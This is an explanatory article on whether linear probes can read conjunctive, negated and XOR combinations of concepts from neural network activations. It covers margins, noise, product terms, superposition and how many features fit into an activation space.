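# Can linear probes read conjunctive and negated concepts from high-dimensional activation spaces?

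## What does it mean for a linear probe to read a concept?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal state to find out whether that state carries a given piece of information. For example, they might train a probe on the state of a language model partway through a sentence to find out whether it carries information about whether the sentence is about a cat. Probes are a standard tool in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A probe may also be able to read combinations of concepts, such as "about a cat and happy in tone" or "about a cat but not happy in tone", depending on how the network arranges those concepts geometrically.

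### Activations, features and probes

Each layer of a neural network computes new lists of numbers from the previous layer's lists. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every position in the text. The list at one layer and one position is called an *activation*. It is a vector h of d numbers, where d is in the thousands for current language models. An activation is therefore a point in d-dimensional space.

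A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "the text mentions a cat". It usually has the value 1 when the property holds and 0 when it does not. A stricter definition is hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to any. They point out that if any function of the input can be a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two. Logical combinations raise the same problem, since "cat and happy" could be a feature in its own right in one network and only a mixture in another.

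The probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by the matching entry of a direction w, adds up the products to get the inner product w·h, and compares the result with a threshold t. It classifies the feature as present if w·h is above t. The points where w·h equals t form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The distance from this hyperplane to the nearest case is the *margin*.

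In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method and compared probes to thermometers, because training a probe does not alter the network. They stressed that a probe's accuracy depends on how a layer represents information as well as on whether the information is present. A later layer never holds more information about the input than an earlier one, and the raw bytes of a photograph contain enough information to determine whether it shows a lion, but a person can't recognise the lion by reading them. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent near the output. They also warned that a probe with very many inputs can memorise its training labels, which makes its accuracy on those labels meaningless.

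Two common ways to find w are logistic regression and the difference of class means. Logistic regression adjusts w and t until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The difference of class means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones, with no fitting. The two methods can disagree even in a network with only two dimensions and two features. Suppose that "cat" adds the vector (1, 0) to the activation, that "happy" adds (1, 1), and that all four cases are equally common.

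| Case | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cat only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Happy only | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The activations with a cat average (1.5, 0.5) and those without average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is (1, 0). This is the vector that "cat" adds, but it makes a bad probe because "cat only" and "happy only" both give a reading of 1. Logistic regression tends towards the separating line with the widest margin, which here gives the probe the direction (1, −1). With a threshold of 0.5, this probe classifies every case correctly, with a margin of about 0.35. Its direction is perpendicular to the vector for "happy", so adding "happy" doesn't change the reading.

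A feature therefore has a *representation vector*, which it adds to the activation, and a *probe vector*, which reads it, and the two can differ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with the same pair of features. Which vector a researcher wants depends on the purpose. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the difference of means with logistic regression on true and false statements in LLaMA-2 language models. The difference of means classified about as well, and its directions had more causal influence on the models' outputs. For data like the training set, they also correct the mean difference for the spread within each class. In the example above, with a little noise added, this correction changes the direction from (1, 0) to very nearly (1, −1).

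### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The example took for granted that each feature adds a fixed vector. That assumption is the core of the *linear representation hypothesis*. For m features with values z₁ to z_m and representation vectors a₁ to a_m, it says

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

The features may be very complicated functions of the text, but the activation is a linear function of the features. Garg and colleagues call this linear representation. They distinguish it from linear accessibility, the claim that an inner product with some probe vector recovers each feature value z to within a small error.

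Researchers have not settled how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, against two in 2022, and found that the papers mean different things by it. The strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some features this way, has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes a family of hypotheses. Whether a feature appears linear also depends heavily on how one defines it. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello, where probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62 to 75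 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99 per cent.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular vectors, but many more that are *nearly* perpendicular. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using such vectors. If wᵢ is the probe vector for feature i, its reading is the sum of zⱼ(wᵢ·aⱼ) over all features j, so every other active feature with a nonzero wᵢ·aⱼ shifts the result. This effect is called *interference*, and it stays tolerable when few features are active at once. The *sparsity* k is the largest number of features active on any input, and k, d and the permitted error together limit how many features fit.

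Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

Sparsity can let linear probes read more features than the space has dimensions. Suppose five features are represented in a plane by unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart, and each vector serves as its own probe. If at most one feature is active, its probe reads 1 and the others read at most 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies it. If two can be active, no threshold works for these probes, because an absent feature reads 0.62 when both its neighbours are active, while a present feature reads only 0.19 when one of the two features farthest from it is also active.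 Changing the probe's direction would not help. The first and third vectors add up to 0.62 times the second, so the activation for "first and third" lies on the line segment between the activations for "nothing" and "second only". The first feature is absent at both ends of this segment but present at a point between them, so no linear boundary can separate the two cases.

### Separable, represented, usable

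"Linearly represented" covers several standards of different strictness. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, define three.

- A feature is *linearly separable* if some direction gives every input with the feature a higher reading than every input without it. The gap may be as small as one likes.
- A feature is *linearly represented with error ε* if some direction, with a constant added where needed, returns its value, 0 or 1, to within ε on every input.
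- A set of features is *ReLU-linearly represented* if the readings come close to the true values after a ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers by zero. Here the error is an average over inputs, so rare large mistakes can pass.

The ReLU makes negative interference harmless by setting it to zero. In the pentagon, a single active feature gives each of the two far corners a reading of −0.81, which is a large error under the ε standard but no error after the ReLU.

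A feature can be separable and yet hardly usable. Suppose that inputs without A have readings from −1 to −0.01 on some axis, and inputs with A have readings from 0.01 to 1. A threshold at zero classifies every input correctly, but a disturbance of 0.02 can flip an input near the threshold. No rescaling of the axis brings the error ε below 0.49, which is barely better than the 0.5 from a probe that always returns one half. Now suppose that B has the same two ranges on another axis, and that the next layer adds the two readings as a first step towards computing "A and B". If both readings are 0.01, both features are present and the sum is 0.02. If the reading is 1 for A and −0.01 for B, then B is absent but the sum is 0.99, so the sum puts the two cases in the wrong order. If each reading were instead within 0.05 of 0 when its feature is absent and within 0.05 of 1 when it is present, the sum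 minus 1 would be at least 0.9 when both features are present and at most 0.1 otherwise.

Hänni and colleagues consider the limiting case where the clusters touch. Their activations fill a square with both coordinates x and y between −1 and 1; A is true when x is above zero and B when y is. A single ReLU layer can make "A and B" separable there, contrary to their claim that none can. The smaller of x and y is above zero exactly when A and B are both true, and it equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y), which requires only three units. Their argument instead supports the claim that such a layer never linearly represents "A and B" with an error below one half, because its output changes gradually and cannot jump from near 0 to near 1 at the border.

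### Classifying, storing and using

People who conclude from a probe's success that the network "has" the concept often conflate three claims: that a probe can classify the feature, that the network stores the feature as a direction, and that the network uses it.

A probe can classify successfully even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained image network and found that its random layers alone reduced the error in recognising handwritten digits from 8 to 2 per cent. A probe can also succeed when the concept contributes very little to the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a speech model tuned to identify speakers. Probes could recover phonetic information from its top layers, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to a reconstruction of the activations there. Those features may still have a direction, because a small contribution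 can lie along one, but the result shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a concept contributes to the activations.

A probe can show that a feature is readable, but only an intervention on the network can settle whether the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on a vision model that counts objects. In its final layer, probes accurately read the count from activations that could be replaced without changing the model's answer. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a language model. They split a truth probe into components using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many rarely active directions. The components best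 aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

### Two features and two kinds of "not"

Two binary features A and B give four cases: neither, A only, B only, and both. Each logical combination of A and B selects some of these cases. "A and B" selects "both", "A and not B" selects "A only", and "exactly one of A and B" (XOR) selects "A only" and "B only". To read a combination, a probe's hyperplane must separate the selected cases from the rest.

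The "not" in "A and not B" means that feature B is absent, so z_B is 0 and B adds nothing to the activation. Reversing the signs of w and t turns a probe for B into a probe for its absence. This swaps the sides of the hyperplane without moving it.

Negation in a text is different from the absence of a feature. A paragraph on tax law lacks the feature "mentions a cat", but the sentence "There is no cat in the kitchen" has it. The kitchen sentence also contains *sentence negation*, which reverses what a sentence claims, changing its *polarity* from affirmative to negated. Sentence negation is itself a feature that can be present.

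Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, isolated a negation vector in six open language models. They averaged the difference in activation between 150 negated sentences and their affirmative counterparts, then added the resulting vector to the activations of new sentences while the model translated them. In Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, adding the vector produced negated translations of 98 per cent of affirmative English sentences, and subtracting it removed the negation from 88 per cent of negated ones. Random vectors typically had no effect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found a direction that roughly separates "Y" from "not Y" from the early layers on, but argues that adding a "not" vector cannot by itself account for how models understand negation. A model's activations may well encode that a sentence contains "not" without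 encoding what the whole sentence claims.

We therefore need to know which combinations of A and B a probe can classify correctly in all four cases, using one direction and one threshold, while the other features in the activation vary. We also need to know what the network must already have computed for the probe to do this.

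## Which logical combinations can one direction separate?

Suppose that an activation carries only two features, A and B, with values a and b that are each 0 or 1. Let u_A and u_B be their representation vectors, both of length 1 and, for the moment, at right angles. Then

h = a·u_A + b·u_B.

A probe with direction w has the reading w·h = a(w·u_A) + b(w·u_B), so w affects the reading only through the two numbers α = w·u_A and β = w·u_B. The reading is 0 for "neither", α for "A only", β for "B only", and α + β for "both". Increasing d doesn't allow any other pattern of readings, because the four activations still lie in one plane. If the activation also carries other features and these stay fixed, they shift all four readings by the same amount, which a different threshold can offset.

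### AND, OR and "A and not B"

Two directions, with their reversals, cover half of the sixteen possible functions of A and B.

| Case | Reading along u_A + u_B | Reading along u_A − u_B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

Along the direction u_A + u_B, only activations with both concepts exceed a threshold of 1.5, so a probe with that threshold reads "A and B". If the threshold is 0.5, activations with either concept or both exceed it, so the probe reads "A or B". Because conjunction and disjunction share a direction, a researcher also needs to know the threshold to tell which one a probe reads.

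For "A and not B", the direction is u_A − u_B and the threshold is 1/2, which only the "A only" reading exceeds. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) gives the same test as x₁ − x₂ > 0. The weight on B need not be exactly −1. If α is 1 and β is −s, the readings for neither, A only, B only and both are 0, 1, −s and 1 − s. "A only" is highest for any positive s, although a very small s leaves a very small gap.

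When s = 0, the test fails because "A only" and "both" give the same reading. This happens when the probe is perpendicular to u_B. Projecting B's direction out of the activation also makes the reading independent of B, so the probe can't exclude cases where B is present.

As with a single feature, reversing the signs of w and t negates a whole combination. "A and B" becomes "not both", with direction −u_A − u_B and threshold −1.5. "A or B" becomes "neither", and "A and not B" becomes "B or not A". In total, one direction and one threshold can separate 14 of the 16 functions of A and B: these six, "B and not A" and its negation, the four that depend on only one feature, and the two constants, "always" and "never". The remaining two are XOR and its negation, "both or neither".

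### Why XOR fails

A probe for XOR would need α > t and β > t, because "A only" and "B only" are the positive cases. Adding these gives α + β > 2t. The probe would also need readings no higher than t for "neither" and "both", so 0 ≤ t and α + β ≤ t. Adding these gives α + β ≤ 2t. No choice of α, β and t satisfies both inequalities.

The four activations are the corners of a square, and XOR groups opposite corners together. The square's diagonals cross at its centre, so the centre is halfway between the two positive cases and also halfway between the two negative ones. A hyperplane that separated the cases would need to have the centre on both sides, which is impossible. If u_A and u_B are not at right angles, the square becomes a parallelogram, but its diagonals still cross at their midpoints, so the same argument applies.

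Minsky and Papert gave the inequalities for "both or neither" and then a second proof that extends to more features. The second proof uses the fact that swapping A and B doesn't change whether XOR is true. If some pair of weights worked, the swapped pair would work too, and so would their average, which gives A and B the same weight. The reading would then depend only on how many features are active. It would have to rise above the threshold when that number goes from 0 to 1 and fall below it again when the number goes from 1 to 2. But the reading changes by the same amount at each step, so it can't rise and then fall.

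When the four combinations of A and B are equally common, the best score for XOR is 75 per cent, since an "A or B" probe gets three cases right and no linear probe gets all four. When they are not equally common, the best score is 1 minus the share of the rarest case, because for any one case, some probe gets that case wrong and the other three right. For example, if A and B each occur in 10 per cent of texts, independently of each other, only 1 per cent of texts contain both. An "A or B" probe then scores 99 per cent on XOR without reading XOR.

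This limit was known long before probing. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that learns to recognise patterns. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) defined it as a device that multiplies the result of each of many simple tests by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. A linear probe has the same form but uses the entries of the activation instead of test results.

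The book's introduction uses the XOR contradiction to prove that a perceptron can't distinguish connected figures from disconnected ones if each of its tests depends only on a small region. The proof uses four long figures. The starting figure is disconnected. A change at its left end connects it, and so does a change at its right end, but both changes together leave it disconnected. If either change alone lifts the sum above the threshold, both together lift it higher, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

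A single weighted sum of the separate features cannot compute XOR. People sometimes wrongly retell this history as a proof that no neural network can compute it. In the 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert had already written XOR's negation as a weighted sum by adding the product x₁x₂ as an input.

### More than two features

As the number of features n grows, separable functions quickly become a tiny minority. *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives the counts in the third column. Dividing each count by the total number of functions, 2^(2ⁿ), gives the share that is separable.

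| Features | All functions | Separable functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

*What Perceptrons Can Compute*, a chapter of a university course, calls the figure for two inputs "deceptively optimistic". But for concept probing, the shares for larger n are probably too pessimistic, because the combinations people name are often separable, while most of the functions in the second column are arbitrary lists of cases.

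One direction can separate any conjunction, regardless of how many features it has or which are negated. The direction adds the vectors of the features that must be present and subtracts the vectors of those that must be absent. For "A and B and not C", the reading is a + b − c, which is 2 when the conjunction is true and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases. "At least two of A, B and C" works with a + b + c and the same threshold. "A, and also B or C" works with 2a + b + c and a threshold of 2.5.

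One direction cannot separate "(A and B) or (C and D)". The positive cases "A and B only" and "C and D only" have activations that add up to u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D, and so do the negative cases "A and C only" and "B and D only". As with XOR, the equal sums mean that no direction can put both positive cases above a threshold and both negative cases below it. "If A then B, otherwise C" fails for the same reason. "Exactly one of A, B and C" also fails, because with equal weights the reading would have to rise and then fall as the number of active features grows.

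### The cost of a combination

A separable combination can still be hard to read when activations are noisy, and the margin determines how much noise a probe tolerates. Suppose a probe reads the conjunction of n features with perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_n. Its unit direction is (u₁ + … + u_n)/√n. The reading is √n when all n features are present and (n − 1)/√n when one is missing, a gap of 1/√n. The best threshold is halfway between these readings, so the margin is 1/(2√n). Requiring some features to be absent doesn't change the margin, because it only mirrors the arrangement of activations.

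With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 in every direction, the probe makes more errors near the threshold as the conjunction gets longer. For a single feature the margin is 0.5, or 2.5 standard deviations, and noise pushes a case across the threshold 0.6 per cent of the time. For two features the margin falls to 0.35 and the error rises to 3.9 per cent. For ten features the margin is 0.16, and the probe misses 21 per cent of the activations that have all ten and accepts 21 per cent of those that have nine. An activation with eight features is three times as far from the threshold, and the probe accepts it less than 1 per cent of the time. Few random texts have exactly nine of the ten features, so testing the probe on random texts would reveal few of its false positives.

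Much of this loss comes from adding the readings before applying a threshold. At the same noise level, ten separate probes, each with its own threshold, would all be right about a complete case 94 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the single direction.

The angle between two features also matters. Related concepts may have similar representation vectors. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between u_A and u_B, so ρ is 0 for perpendicular vectors and close to 1 for nearly parallel ones.

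To read "A and B", the probe must separate "both" from "A only" and "B only", each of which lacks one representation vector. A unit vector along u_A + u_B has an inner product of √((1+ρ)/2) with both u_A and u_B, so the margin is half that, 0.5√((1+ρ)/2). To read "A and not B", the probe must separate "A only" from "neither" and "both". A unit vector along u_A − u_B has an inner product of √((1−ρ)/2) with "A only" and 0 with the other two, so the margin is 0.5√((1−ρ)/2). The table also shows how often noise of 0.2 flips a case that lies at the margin.

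| ρ | Margin for "A and B" | Error | Margin for "A and not B" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 3.9% | 0.35 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 0.25 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.9% | 0.16 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.7% | 0.08 | 35% |

When two concepts have similar vectors, their conjunction is easier to read, but excluding one from the other is harder. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, most of what "cat" adds to the activation lies along a direction that "dog" shares. Subtracting the "dog" vector cancels that part and leaves the probe only a small remainder. "About a cat but not about a dog" is then harder to read than "about a cat but not about tax". At ρ = 0.8, excluding one similar concept leaves a margin of 0.5√0.1, the same as for a conjunction of ten perpendicular features.

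These margins and error rates were calculated from idealised vectors with an assumed noise level, not measured in a network. They show that an exclusion can fail in practice even when a separating direction exists, and that the similarity of the two concepts is the quantity to check.

### Separating the cases and returning the value

A linear probe that classifies "A and B" perfectly doesn't return its truth value. When neither concept, only A, only B, or both are present, the readings along u_A + u_B are 0, 1, 1 and 2, while the values of "A and B" are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Shifting and rescaling the readings can bring them closer to these values but can't make all four match.

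Let g(a, b) be any linear readout, that is, a constant plus w·h. Its four values are c, c + α, c + β and c + α + β, and so

g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(1,0) + g(0,1).

The values of "A and B" don't obey this equation, because the left side is 0 + 1 = 1 and the right side is 0 + 0 = 0. The readout's four errors must together make up this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The readout a/2 + b/2 − 1/4 attains this limit, with an error of exactly 1/4 for every input. The same limit holds for "A or B" and "A and not B". For XOR, the left side should be 0 and the right side 2, so the worst error is at least 1/2. A readout that returns 1/2 for every input attains this limit, so the best linear readout of XOR carries no information about it.

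None of this depends on the dimension d. The bound comes from the parallelogram that the four activations form, and they still form one when d is ten thousand.

The bound for "A and B" also follows from the fact that XOR isn't linearly separable. XOR equals A + B − 2(A and B). If a linear readout gave "A and B" with an error below 1/4, substituting it into this formula would give XOR with an error below 1/2, and a threshold of 1/2 would separate it. Every linear readout of "A and B" must therefore have an error of at least 1/4.

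The more features a conjunction has, the less accurately one direction can return its value as a number. By the averaging argument of Minsky and Papert, equal weights are as good as any for a conjunction of n features, and the best readout then has a worst-case error of (n − 1)/(2n), which is 1/3 for three features and 0.45 for ten. Under the definitions of Hänni and colleagues, a ten-feature conjunction is therefore linearly separable but not linearly represented with any useful error.

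### What a product term changes

The equation breaks down if the activation contains a *product term*, a component that appears only when A and B are both true:

h = a·u_A + b·u_B + ab·u_AB.

Suppose that u_AB points out of the plane of u_A and u_B. The activation for "both" then leaves the plane, and the parallelogram becomes a tetrahedron. A linear readout can take any four values at the corners of a tetrahedron, so all sixteen functions become readable without error. The product ab, written AB for short, is the only addition needed:

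| Case | AB | A and not B = A − AB | A or B = A + B − AB | XOR = A + B − 2AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A product term that stays inside the plane is less useful. If, for example, the effects of A and B saturate so that "both" lies at 0.3(u_A + u_B) instead of u_A + u_B, XOR becomes separable, because the readings along u_A + u_B are 0 for neither, 1 for A only, 1 for B only and 0.6 for both, and a threshold of 0.8 works. But "both" now lies inside the triangle formed by the other three activations, so no line can separate it from them and "A and B" becomes unreadable. For any four points in a plane, there is at least one way of dividing them that no line can achieve. If they form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Otherwise,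 one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others (or on a line between two of them), and no line can separate that point from the rest.

The margin for XOR also depends on the size of the product term. If u_AB is perpendicular to the other two vectors and has length c, a readout that returns XOR needs a direction of length √(2 + 4/c²), and the margin is half the reciprocal of that length. With c = 1, the length is 2.4 and the margin is 0.20. With c = 0.1, the length is 20 and the margin is 0.025. A readout that returns A alone needs a direction of length 1 in both cases, so its margin is 0.5. A probe can therefore classify XOR without error on clean data even when the product term that makes this possible is very small.

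*Compressed Computation* (2025) reports such a difference in a toy model of a network that computes the AND of pairs of its inputs. A linear readout from groups of neurons can recover either a single input, A, or the XOR of two inputs, A and B, but its largest weight is 4 for A and 13.3 for XOR. The paper argues that this matters when A and XOR have identical labels in the training data, as they do if B is absent from every example. A training method that penalises large weights will then tend towards the direction for A, and the resulting probe is more likely to keep working once B appears.

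Minsky and Papert proved that every function of n true-or-false features can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of those features with whole-number weights. They defined the *order* of a function as the smallest k for which some weighted sum of products, each combining at most k features, gives the right answer after a threshold. Conjunctions have order 1, since separate features are enough. XOR has order 2 because it needs a product of two features.

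"Exactly M of n features" also has order 2, for any n. For "exactly one", the test adds 1 for each active feature, subtracts 2 for each active pair, and checks whether the result is at least 1. The result is 1 with one active feature, 0 with two, and −3 with three. Parity, which is true when the number of active features is odd, has order n because no collection of smaller products can replace the product of all n features. A network whose activations contain the product of every pair of features would therefore make every combination of two features readable, but not the parity of three.

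### When the features are graded

The results above assume that A and B are exactly 0 or 1. Real features may come in degrees, in which case the results hold only if the degrees cluster tightly around two values.

Suppose that two features have strengths x and y, independently and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that A is true when x is above 0.5 and B is true when y is. A line can separate each feature on its own. "A and B" is true in the upper right quarter of the square, and no straight line separates that quarter from the rest. The point (1, 0.4) has A but not B, and (0.4, 1) has B but not A. Any line with both points on one side also has their midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), on that side, but the midpoint has both A and B. The best line is x + y = 4/3, which misclassifies one twelfth of the square, so a linear probe for the conjunction could reach at most about 92 per cent accuracy,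 even without noise. "A and not B" is true in another quarter of the square and has the same limit.

Apart from its scale, this is the square of touching clusters from Hänni and colleagues, where separating "A and B" takes a ReLU layer.

Minsky and Papert found a more drastic version with features that are strictly 0 or 1. Take three large groups of features, such as words about food, service and price. "More food words than price words" is separable, because each active food word can add 1 and each price word subtract 1, with a threshold of 0. "More service words than price words" is separable in the same way. A review with four food words and one price word meets only the food condition, and one with four service words and one price word meets only the service condition. Halfway between them is a review with two food words, two service words and one price word, which meets both conditions,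 so the conjunction isn't separable. Adding products of pairs or triples of features doesn't make it separable in general, because the order of such a conjunction grows without limit as the groups get larger.

When two conditions are each separable, their XOR can be easier to separate than their AND, which reverses the ranking for simple features. For each condition, the reading minus its threshold is positive when the condition holds and negative when it doesn't, so the product of the two differences is negative exactly when one condition holds and the other fails. Products of pairs are therefore enough for the XOR, as Minsky and Papert showed, while the AND may need arbitrarily large products.

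Features that are linearly represented with a small error ε don't have this problem. Adding the two readouts identifies "A and B" for any ε below 1/4, because the lowest possible sum when both features are present, 2 − 2ε, is then greater than the highest possible sum when at least one is missing, 1 + 2ε. Subtracting one readout from the other identifies "A and not B" with the same limit. A conjunction of n features requires ε < 1/(2n), so with ten features each reading must be within 0.05 of its true value. When an activation holds many features in superposition, interference between them accounts for part of this allowed error.

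## How many concepts fit into one activation space?

An activation space can hold more features than it has dimensions if the features' vectors are nearly perpendicular, but interference between them limits how many a probe can read. The *superposition hypothesis* is that neural networks store extra features in this way. Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its current form in 2022 and credited earlier interpretability papers with the idea.

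### Counting nearly perpendicular vectors

Random vectors are enough to show how much room an activation space has. We can build each vector by tossing a coin for each of its d entries, writing 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails, which gives the vector length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be 1/d or −1/d, so most of the terms cancel. Its typical size is 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, when d is 4,096.

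Large overlaps are very rare. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the probability that two vectors overlap by more than μ in either direction is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). A set of m vectors has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair overlaps too much is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for all the pairs (the *union bound*), so it is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). Setting this equal to a failure probability δ and solving for m gives

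m = √δ · e^(dμ²/4).

Any δ below 1 proves that a suitable set of m vectors exists, because if every set failed, the probability of failure would be 1. For d = 4,096 and δ = 1/2, the formula gives these numbers:

| Largest overlap μ | Vectors guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.10 | about 20,000 |
| 0.15 | about 7 billion |
| 0.20 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The guaranteed number of vectors grows exponentially with d. At μ = 0.1, doubling d from 4,096 to 8,192 raises it from 20,000 to about 550 million. The guarantee is very weak for small overlaps. At μ = 0.05 and d = 4,096, it gives only nine vectors, although 4,096 perpendicular vectors also meet the condition.

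### Reading a feature while others are active

Small overlaps between pairs of vectors don't guarantee that a probe can read sums of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They are spread as far apart as possible in the plane, but they add up to zero. An input with all three features therefore has the same activation as an input with none, and no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the two.

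Sparsity limits how far the overlaps can add up. If at most k features are active, each with the value 1, and no two vectors overlap by more than μ, the interference in any reading is at most kμ. With k = 20 and a permitted error of 0.5, μ must be at most 0.025. At d = 4,096 the formula then guarantees a single vector, so it's useless. Solving it for d instead gives

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ),

which is about 90,000 dimensions for a million features.

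This figure is the bound the argument gives for random vectors, but a structured arrangement needs far fewer dimensions. One such arrangement uses 61 × 61 = 3,721 dimensions, treated as the cells of a square grid. Each feature has a different polynomial of degree at most three, calculated modulo 61, whose graph passes through one cell in each of the 61 columns. The feature's vector has the entry 1/√61 in those cells and zero everywhere else. This gives 61⁴, or nearly 14 million, features. Two different polynomials agree in at most three columns, so their vectors have a dot product of at most 3/61. With 20 active features, the dot product of the activation with a feature's vector is at most 60/61 if that feature is absent and at least 1 if it is present. A threshold in this very narrow gap classifies every feature correctly on every input. There is no reason to expect a trained network to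 find this arrangement, but it shows that a million features, with 20 active at once, can fit into fewer than 4,096 dimensions even in the worst case.

The worst case assumes all overlaps push a reading in the same direction. With random vectors, some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. The typical interference from k active features is √(k/d), which is about 0.07 for k = 20 and d = 4,096. A threshold of 0.5 is about seven standard deviations above the mean reading of an absent feature.

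Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turned this observation into a guarantee. For any one set of k active features and randomly chosen vectors, all m readings are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For a million features, k = 20, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/2, about 2,400 dimensions are enough. With 4,096 dimensions, the probability of any bad reading among the million is at most 1 in 65,000. Vompa ran simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features. A Gaussian approximation of the interference closely matched the failure rates when failures were rare.

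Both results can be true of the same vectors because there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million, so even if only a tiny share of these sets cause errors, that is still a huge number of sets. For example, among a million random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the 20 that overlap most with an absent feature's vector together produce a reading of about 1.4 for that feature, more than it would contribute if it were present. A randomly chosen set of 20 will almost never be that set.

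In real text, however, related concepts tend to occur together and often have similar vectors, so the active features are not a random set. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December", whose vectors can overlap in a way that makes each concept easier to read when both are present. The same overlap can cause errors on "Christmas in July". A probe for "A and not B" depends on such unusual cases, where one concept appears without another that usually accompanies it, so the typical-case figures are probably too optimistic for this probe.

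### Why linear reading costs more than storage

The worst-case guarantee for random vectors grows with k². Garg and colleagues asked whether better-chosen vectors could avoid this. Their theorems concern the smallest d that allows both linear representation and linear accessibility of m features with an error below ε. This bound must hold for every input with at most k nonzero features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A designer may choose any representation and probe vectors.

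The table leaves out constant factors that depend on ε. Its last column shows how much each expression grows when k rises from 20 to 40 with a million features.

| Decoder | Dimensions | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe per feature: sufficient | k² log m | 4 times |
| One linear probe per feature: necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 3 times |
| Nonlinear decoder: sufficient | k log(m/k) | 1.9 times |

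In all three rows, the total number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so the space can hold exponentially many features as its dimension grows. The required dimension grows much faster with the number of features active at once, and the factor this number contributes is nearly squared for a linear probe compared with a nonlinear decoder.

The last row comes from *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, from a small number of measurements. Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho published its central results in 2006. Among the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For suitable representation vectors, this is exactly the true list. The decoder solves for all features together, so it can attribute an overlap to the feature that caused it. A linear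 probe uses the same direction for every input, so it can't make this correction.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a large gap of this kind in simulations. With 10,000 features, linear probes scored below 0.1 on a measure of how well they recovered the features, even though they were trained on the true feature values. A sparse search given the true representation vectors scored at least 0.83 on kinds of input outside the training data, so the features were still in the activations. But nobody knows the true vectors for a real network, and estimates from sparse autoencoders were too inaccurate for the search to help.

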